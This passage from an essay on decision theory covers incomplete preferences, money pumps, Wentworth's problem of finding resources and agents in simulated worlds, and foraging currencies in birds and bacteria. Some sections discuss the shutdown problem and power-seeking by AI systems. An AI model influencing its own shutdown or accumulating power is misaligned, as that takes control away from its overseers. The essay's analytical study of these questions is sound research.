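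Thornley accepts that this could happen, but says it depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, taking B would have let it swap for an improved A, and half the time, taking A would have let it swap for an improved B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing the improvement is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is, so it gains nothing by filling the gap in either direction. If the first case has a probability of 60%, always choosing B lowers the chance to 40%, but foresight would lower it to zero. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore most convincing for a short-sighted agent in a predictable environment. That could describe some trained AI systems, but it doesn't show that every capable agent will fill its gaps.

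### Whether choices can reveal a gap

Another reply is that only revealed preferences matter. If an agent with gaps in its preferences settles on a plan and sticks to it, perhaps it behaves just like an agent without gaps. Wentworth raised this objection to Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which develops a more general version of the rule that blocks the money pump. Petersen's agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and rejects any that was worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

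In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen answered with an example, restated here with the two jobs. When the options are law, law + $1 and music, the agent takes either law + $1 or music. A utility function that assigns these two equal utility would predict this. But it would also predict that the agent always takes music + $1 when the options are law + $1, music and music + $1, and the agent might still take law + $1. An observer can therefore detect the gap by watching the agent face both menus many times, but not from a single choice, because some complete ranking would fit it.

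Payments can reveal a gap too. Wentworth came to this through the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing a useful AI system that doesn't try to influence whether people switch it off. Thornley's proposed solution uses gaps between outcomes in which the shutdown happens at different times. Suppose a system will pay $5 to get a better result, P, instead of a worse one, Q, when someone presses its shutdown button. It won't pay even $1 to move from Q to U, a result in which nobody presses the button, or from U to P. A single quasi-linear utility function would require

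u(P) − u(Q) ≥ 5, u(U) − u(Q) ≤ 1 and u(P) − u(U) ≤ 1.

The last two conditions make P worth at most $2 more than Q, which contradicts the first. So either the system has a gap or something else, such as a large wealth effect, explains its refusals.

These refusals may not last if the system can plan ahead. A commenter pointed out that a system might go from one unpressed state through a pressed one to a better unpressed state. Refusing this route would pass up a sure gain, but taking it would mean influencing the button. Petersen replied that his rule alone isn't meant to solve the shutdown problem, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. He also argued that repeated choices don't shrink the set of options the agent finds acceptable if it has anticipated the possible offers, and that unexpected options can shrink it only so far. Gaps can therefore persist in a far-sighted agent's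 behaviour, but refusing each swap separately isn't a reliable sign of a gap.

### Would AI systems avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales questions a different step in the argument, the assumption that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation. He accepts that agents with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped, but he doubts that the benefits of immunity outweigh the drawbacks.

Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their three-person board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales infers that the danger of exploitation is small in practice or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods involved. A swindler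 who can't run one can still lie or use force.

Making an AI system immune to exploitation takes effort that developers could spend on improving it in other ways, and maximising expected utility exactly can require too much computation. A system with circular preferences might also object to a successor without them. If the system prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources on getting what the original system considers the worse option.

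An agent can choose a dominated strategy even when nobody is trying to exploit it, as Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem illustrates, so Bales's point about exploiters doesn't cover every kind of waste. His point about costs still applies, especially to small gaps. One commenter on the wider debate noted that any agent with limited precision will have slightly incomplete preferences, and that the money it loses may be less than the cost of working out finer ones.

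None of these replies supplies the theorem that Thornley said was missing. Bales does allow a weaker prediction, that development may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. For an agent that doesn't keep track of what it has turned down, this pressure should depend on how wide its gaps are and how often it trades across them. A trading program with a $5 gap could lose up to $5,000 in a thousand round trips, while someone who chooses a career once loses nothing by being torn between options. We should therefore expect payments to give narrow intervals for things an agent trades often, and perhaps very wide ones for choices it rarely makes.

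## How to recognise such a resource in an unfamiliar system

In every case so far, somebody had already decided what counted as a payment, but in Wentworth's programming task we have to work that out ourselves. We can look up the state of every particle at every moment in his simulated world with strange physics, but nothing marks any of them as an agent or a possession. He also wanted to be able to infer something from the list of resources about the utility functions of whatever lives there. He hoped an answer would separate the physical systems that contain agents from those that don't, and would give a limit on how precisely a system could steer the world, given how coherent it is.

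John Conway's Game of Life is a simple example of such a world. It is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, an off cell switches on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on. A group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and a larger pattern called a glider gun produces a new glider every 30 steps, forever. We can count gliders and add the counts. But a glider might start one machine built in the grid and destroy a different one, so we can't say whether more gliders are better without knowing which machine we mean.

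So the definition is circular. A resource is something useful to an agent, and Wentworth wanted to use resources to find the agents.

The problem may still be solvable, since we can often solve for two unknowns together. A program could pair every part of the world with every quantity and keep the pairs in which the part never wastes the quantity. But too many pairs would pass. For example, mass is additive, and if we suppose that a rock prefers more mass to less, the rock never wastes any, because it never has a choice. Wentworth doesn't mind excluding rocks by fiat. He cares only about systems that steer some part of the world into a small share of its possible states, but a program would need a test for such steering too.

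One reader suggested a way to find agents without looking for resources, using programs that reason about their own decisions. If such a program could prove something about the unfamiliar world only by assuming that it cooperates with others, that might be a sign of similar agents there. Wentworth objected that low-level physics doesn't include concepts like cooperation. The reader replied that these concepts were part of the detector, not the world under study. That answers the objection as stated, but the detector would find only agents that reason in a similar way, which probably excludes bacteria.

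### Exchange, use and control

Money is easy to exchange for other things, so perhaps the program should look for whatever can be exchanged for many other things, but it would have to pick out the exchanges that an agent could have refused. Physical processes constantly turn one thing into another without anybody choosing, as when a falling stone loses height and gains speed, or a burning log gives off heat.

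It could instead look for things that disappear when something uses them, which would at least exclude knowledge and most tools. Another reader of Wentworth's post proposed looking for systems that produce entropy (roughly, disorder) at an increasing rate. A spreading wildfire passes both tests. Money arguably fails the first, because a dollar still exists after a customer spends it, and control of it has passed to the seller.

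In a simulation, we could test for control by changing what some part of the world does, running the simulation again, and seeing which quantities change. This shows what the part influences, but influence is broader than control. For example, a leaking tank influences the fuel level without controlling it. We also have to choose the part before we can test it, so we need to know roughly where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

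### Useful for almost any goal

The program may not need to know which agent it is dealing with, because nearly every agent will want a resource that helps with nearly every goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy. The article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a superintelligent machine that wants to make as many paperclips, or perhaps diamonds, as possible. Even if we don't know which, we can guess that it will try to get more matter, energy and computing power.

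Wentworth relied on this idea when he expected suitable resources to exist. But we can write such lists only because we already know what people and machines in our world need, and a program facing unfamiliar physics would have to derive its own list.

Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a way to do this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by considering many goals at once. For example, suppose an agent has an anchovy pizza and can either pick up a dollar or leave it. The agent can keep the anchovy pizza either way, but with the dollar it can end up with pepperoni or mushroom instead. If we assign utilities to the three toppings at random, each is equally likely to be best. Two thirds of the time, the agent needs the dollar to get the best topping, and otherwise the dollar does no harm.

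Their theorem generalises this. Suppose one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another choice leaves open, plus some further options. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour the first choice as favour the second. The theorem assumes finitely many states, rewards that depend on states, and an agent that can see the current state and acts optimally.

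The argument depends on the last assumption. Suppose that without the dollar, the agent can still press any of three buttons that do nothing. If we assign utilities to histories, which include the button presses, then three histories follow from leaving the dollar and three from taking it, so half of all random utility functions favour leaving it. Assigning utilities to histories, as Shah did to fit a utility function to a twitching robot, therefore removes the reason to expect agents to want money.

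The theorem also starts from a list of states and a list of actions, so somebody must already have separated the agent from its environment. It covers possible goals without showing which ones agents actually have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none supports a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. A measuring stick requires much less, since the agent only has to prefer a little more of the resource to a little less. But the particular agent we are measuring must have that preference, and it might not, even if most possible goals would produce it.

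### Effects at a distance

Wentworth's own proposal came from an idea he had published nine days before he posed the problem. *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) treats an agent as something that controls a distant target. He pictures many small actions, spread out in space and time, combining to steer the target, much as small antennas can combine their signals into a beam.

One reader of the measuring-stick post proposed a test for resources. By this test, a dollar is a resource because a few keystrokes can use it to move any one of millions of different objects across the world. The reader had no idea how to turn this into a method for a world with strange physics. The important feature of the dollar is that its owner can choose which of these effects it has. The size and distance of an effect can't be enough by themselves, since a spark can burn down a forest miles away.

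Wentworth promised in a comment that his next post would argue for a natural solution based on optimisation at a distance. *Distributed Decisions* (2022), the next post in his sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, proposes one. In his example, a company's cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends an extra 10 cents on each item, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more, and if the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the stores have to sell 10,000 fewer. Most of the information behind each decision stays local, and distant decisions affect one another only through a few totals, such as dollars spent and items made. Wentworth proposes that these totals are the resources.

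This would be an advance because a program might be able to find such totals without knowing what anybody wants, by looking for the small amount of information about one region that matters to another region far away. Wentworth excludes information that no action can change. For example, someone could learn facts about concrete from the shop's walls that are also true of the factory's walls, but those facts aren't a resource.

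He called the proposal an intuitive story and said that a rigorous version would have to show that the resource is additive and that more of it is always better. He considered additivity the more demanding condition mathematically, and referred to his *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) for the argument. There he suggests that, once we know the large-scale summary h of a system, the probability of its detailed state x should have the form

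P(x | h) = P(x) exp(λ(h) · Σ fᵢ(x)) / Z,

where each fᵢ depends only on a small neighbourhood in the system, λ(h) sets how much weight the total gets, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a gas, for instance, fᵢ could be the energy of one molecule and h the temperature. Everything the summary tells us about the details then goes through a sum over small parts, which is why Wentworth hopes that resources will add.

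He gives two partial arguments for the formula. In one, he imagines information passing through a long series of stages, as in a game of telephone. Each stage can lose information but can't recover it, so after many stages every piece is either perfectly preserved or gone. He expects everything except the preserved quantities to become as random as possible, which leads to the exponential form. But this series has only one dimension, so the argument doesn't show that the preserved quantities are sums over different places.

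The other argument looks at which quantities survive when variables are repeatedly redrawn, one at a time. In this case, a theorem from statistics does supply the sum, except for a limited number of variables. Wentworth didn't know whether the quantities that survive redrawing are the same as those that travel over long distances once we allow for approximation.

Even a full proof wouldn't show that the other condition holds, which is that the agent wants more of the resource. Physics has many additive quantities that influence distant things, such as electric charge and momentum, but nobody would expect an agent to prefer more momentum towards the north. The negative of an additive quantity is also additive, so we can't use additivity to determine whether the company wants more dollars or fewer. The answer seems obvious in Wentworth's example because we know what companies are for.

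A reader of *Distributed Decisions* also found it hard to see how anyone could use up a resource if it is information that survives over long distances. The reader considered the reply that money also survives a purchase, and suggested that resources might be things that agents trade. But people need to know how to earn money, so perhaps that knowledge is the more basic resource. Wentworth replied that he shared most of these confusions. He thought a resource had to be a well-preserved summary that also met some condition about control or ownership and about additivity. He added that none of his posts had properly distinguished actions from observations.

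So he published a proposal, but not a solution. His later work on coherence mostly avoids the problem. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) and the toy theorem he published with Lorell a few months later both place value on the distant future and use no resource. The paper's main example is a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number scores. If the player keeps a table of how much each number is worth at each turn, the entries must satisfy the same backward calculation as in the toy theorem.

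This must be true whatever the final numbers are worth, so an observer who finds such a table inside a system can check it without knowing the system's goals. But the observer has to know which moves are possible and recognise the table as a table of values.

### Currencies in physics

Physicists have a general theory of how one resource can price others, and it makes no assumptions about what the agent wants. They start from the set of changes that an agent can make, and write A → B if the agent can turn A into B. Krämer and del Rio (2016), in *Currencies in resource theories*, work out when some of these things can act as a currency for the rest. They add conditions in stages:

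- Order: the agent can turn a larger amount of the currency into a smaller one, but can't turn a smaller amount into a larger one.
- Universality: for everything we want to price, some amount of currency will buy it, and the agent can sell it for some amount, which may be zero.
- Independence: the agent can reduce its currency while leaving everything else unchanged.
- Fairness: the price of a change doesn't depend on how much currency the agent has.

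Order and universality are enough to define prices. The cost of A is the least currency that will buy it, and its yield is the most currency the agent can get by selling it. The yield can't exceed the cost, or the agent could turn less currency into more by buying A and selling it. Suppose A costs 8 units and yields 5, while B costs 4 and yields 3. The agent can turn A into B by selling A for 5 and buying B for 4. It can't turn B into A, because it can't turn anything into something that costs more. If C costs 6 and yields 2, these prices don't determine whether the agent can turn A into C.

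Fairness resembles quasi-linear utility, but it concerns how much currency a change requires rather than how much an agent would pay for it. It can fail in either direction, since a shop might give rich customers a discount in the hope that they will come back, or overcharge someone who has only a large banknote because it has no change. Krämer and del Rio also consider possessions that produce currency without being used up, such as a house with a reliable tenant. If the currency is fair, meaning that having more of it makes nothing cheaper, one such possession is enough to destroy the order. A glider gun in the Game of Life is a possession of this kind, so gliders would be a poor choice of currency there.

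Order and independence together imply that having more currency is never worse, which is part of monotonicity. An agent that has A and a larger amount of currency can get to A and a smaller amount, so it can reach everything it could have reached with less. Its best reachable outcome is then at least as good, whatever its utility function over final outcomes. More is strictly better only if the extra currency buys something the agent wants. The result fails for utility functions over histories, because having currency and throwing it away is a different history from never having had it.

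Krämer and del Rio note that we can always build a currency from the complete list of which things turn into which. We select as many things as we can so that, of any two, one can be turned into the other, and use these as the currency. A program could do this, at least in a small world. Different selections give different currencies, and each may measure only some of the other things. At this stage we can assign the currency any numbers that respect the order, so the amounts needn't add. Fairness helps us choose a scale, since it requires the same change to take the same difference in currency at every level.

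The program would still need to know what the agent can do. In a standard example, two physicists in separate laboratories can do anything to their own particles and talk by phone, but they can't create entanglement, a type of quantum correlation, between the laboratories this way. Pairs of fully entangled particles are therefore valuable to them, and with enough pairs they can produce any other shared quantum state. If they could bring their particles together in one room, they could make as many entangled pairs as they liked, and the pairs would be worthless as currency. Under this theory, we need to find out what an agent can't do instead of what it wants. That is probably easier, but we still have to find the agent.

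Free energy is the most obvious candidate for a physical measuring stick. It is the part of its energy that a system can convert into work, such as lifting a weight, given the temperature of its surroundings. Total energy won't do, because it never changes and so can't be used up. For example, if the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, an ideal engine can get 500 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat at 600 kelvin, but only about 91 joules from the same amount at 330 kelvin. If the surroundings were also at 600 kelvin, the engine would get no work from the 600-kelvin heat.

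Anything that does work needs a source of free energy, so this candidate covers every agent in our world. But it also covers wildfires, which aren't agents, and much of the free energy around an agent may be useless to it, as the energy in a lump of coal is to a starling. The Game of Life has no law of conservation of energy, so a program that looked for free energy there might find nothing to measure.

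### What a bacterium spends

Biologists face a less extreme version of the problem. They know where the organism is, but not which quantity it behaves as though it were trying to save or collect. In his exchange with Shah, Wentworth wanted to know in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected-utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. Shah thought the limited resources of a particular system like the bacterium would often be easy to identify.

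*E. coli* swims towards sugar, although it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explained that it compares concentrations over time. Sugar outside the cell changes the number of phosphate groups on certain molecules, but the number returns to its baseline if the concentration stays high. The number stays high only while the concentration is rising, and low while the concentration is falling, so the cell can detect whether it is swimming towards more sugar.

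This seems to make sugar the measuring stick, but the cell doesn't always use sugar sparingly. When sugar is plentiful and the cell is growing fast, it burns some of the sugar only partly and releases the rest as acetate, even if it has enough oxygen to get more energy by burning it completely. An observer who measured success in energy per gram of sugar would call this waste. Markus Basan and colleagues argued in 2015 that the cell is saving protein, because complete burning requires more protein for the same supply of energy and a fast-growing cell needs that protein for growth.

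What *E. coli* is short of depends on how fast it is growing, so the scarce resource is a little harder to identify than Shah suggested. Biologists could identify it because they had an independent standard of success. Natural selection favours cells that grow and divide, so researchers can ask which way of using protein and sugar gives the fastest growth. In a world with strange physics, we might not know that anything reproduces, so we might lack such a standard.

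### Birds that choose between walking and flying

Researchers who study animal foraging call the quantity that an animal's choices seem to maximise a "currency", and they test different currencies against each other. In *To walk or to fly?*, Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001) gave starlings a choice between walking for food, which uses little energy but brings in food slowly, and flying for it, which uses a lot of energy but brings in food quickly. For each of 11 amounts of flying per food reward, they adjusted the amount of walking per reward until the birds were indifferent between the two.

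They compared these indifference points with the predictions of three currencies. As an invented example, suppose a reward contains 100 units of energy. Flying to earn it takes 10 seconds and uses 4 units a second, while walking uses 1 unit a second. The table shows how long the walk would have to last to match the flight under each currency.

| Currency | How to calculate it | Value for flying | Equally good walk |
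|---|---|---|---|
| Gross rate | energy gained ÷ time | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Net rate | (energy gained − energy spent) ÷ time | 6 | about 14 seconds |
| Efficiency | energy gained ÷ energy spent | 2.5 | 40 seconds |

The starlings' choices best fitted the net rate of energy gain. This is a proper test of a measuring stick, because each currency gave a numerical prediction that could have been wrong. The net rate treats energy as additive, since it subtracts the energy the bird uses from the energy it gains. It also depends on a second resource, time, so we couldn't have predicted the choices from energy alone.

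But the birds spent only part of the available time looking for food, and none of the three currencies explained why they rested the remainder of the time. Bautista and colleagues suggested that other factors, such as the risk of meeting a predator, might differ between feeding and resting but be about the same for walking and flying. If that's right, net energy per second measures how much better one way of feeding is for a starling than another, but not how much better feeding is than resting.

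Time may also be scarcer in some seasons than in others. *Test of theory of foraging mode* (2021) reports that goldcrests, tiny birds that feed in spruce trees, searched for food all day and after dusk from late autumn to early spring. In summer, parents feeding young that had just left the nest also searched intensively, but other adults often rested and sang.

The goldcrests hovered to catch food when it was abundant, which takes a lot of energy, and used less demanding methods when it was scarce. This fits a model in the companion paper *To minimize foraging time, use high‐efficiency, energy‐expensive search and capture methods* (2021), in which birds try to minimise the time they spend feeding. Suppose hovering brings in 3 units of energy an hour for each unit of food density and uses 5 units an hour, while hopping brings in 1 and uses 1. At a density of 3, hovering gives a net gain of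 4 units an hour and hopping gives 2. At a density of 1.5, hopping still gains half a unit an hour, but hovering loses half a unit. A bird that needs a fixed surplus of energy gets it soonest by using the method with the higher net rate, so the model is consistent with the starling experiment.

### Jays whose choices form no single scale

Sometimes no resource can measure an agent's utility. In *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Waite (2001) placed raisins inside tubes so that birds had to go further in to get more of them. The options were one raisin at 28 centimetres, two at 42 and three at 56. The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, so neither the second nor the third raisin was worth the extra 14 centimetres to them. If raisins and distance had fixed values, the jays should clearly have preferred one raisin to three, but they showed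 no such preference.

According to Waite, a single raisin was apparently worth less to the jays when the alternative was three raisins than when it was two. This again individuates options finely, by treating one raisin as a different option depending on the alternative, though a jay can't say why the comparison matters. Waite also used a model to explore when a complicated way of deciding might be adaptive despite producing intransitive choices. The jays' choices are therefore evidence against a fixed scale of value, but they don't prove that the jays were wasting anything, and nobody ran a money pump on them.

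Researchers have found similar inconsistencies in animals other than jays. Waite cites experiments by Sharoni Shafir in 1994, in which some honeybees made intransitive choices between artificial flowers. Bateson and colleagues (2002) noted that the few previous attempts to test animals for rationality had all found violations. Some of these were violations of regularity, the condition that adding an option should never make an animal choose one of the original options more often. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, pointed out that if animals value food on an absolute scale, their choices should be both transitive and regular. She compared starlings' choices between two options with their choices among three, and found that the set of options affected what they preferred.

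The success of the net rate in the earlier starling experiment is therefore less general than it looks. Those birds chose between two ways of feeding at a time, and a currency that predicts such choices well can still fail when a third option is present. An observer who wanted to rely on the currency would have to test that case separately, just as we have to test whether an agent's price for one thing depends on what else it owns.

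### What the biologists already knew

The starling experiment depended on much knowledge that a program facing strange physics wouldn't have. The researchers knew which atoms belonged to the bird, and that walking to a feeder was something the bird did, whereas falling off a perch might not be. They also had reason to think that food mattered to starlings, and they could estimate how much energy flying used. This knowledge left only a few sensible currencies to compare, and 11 indifference points were enough to tell them apart. If the researchers had allowed every quantity calculable from the positions of the bird's atoms, countless currencies would have fitted those points exactly.

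A program that studies a simulated bird would have an advantage over researchers who test live ones. It could return the simulation to an earlier moment and offer the bird a different choice, without the worry that the bird had become less hungry or learned something between trials. The program could also add or remove a little of some quantity and observe how the system's behaviour changed.

Such experiments could show that a system works to keep a quantity from falling, and that it gives up some of it only to bring about certain changes elsewhere. That would be decent evidence that the quantity is a measuring stick, since a passive object like a rock is unlikely to behave this way. But the program would first have to decide which system to test, which quantity to vary and which changes count as outcomes. It could try many combinations, but the more it tried, the more would pass by coincidence.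 The most promising safeguard, which the biologists used, is to fit the currency to some of the system's choices and then check whether it predicts others.
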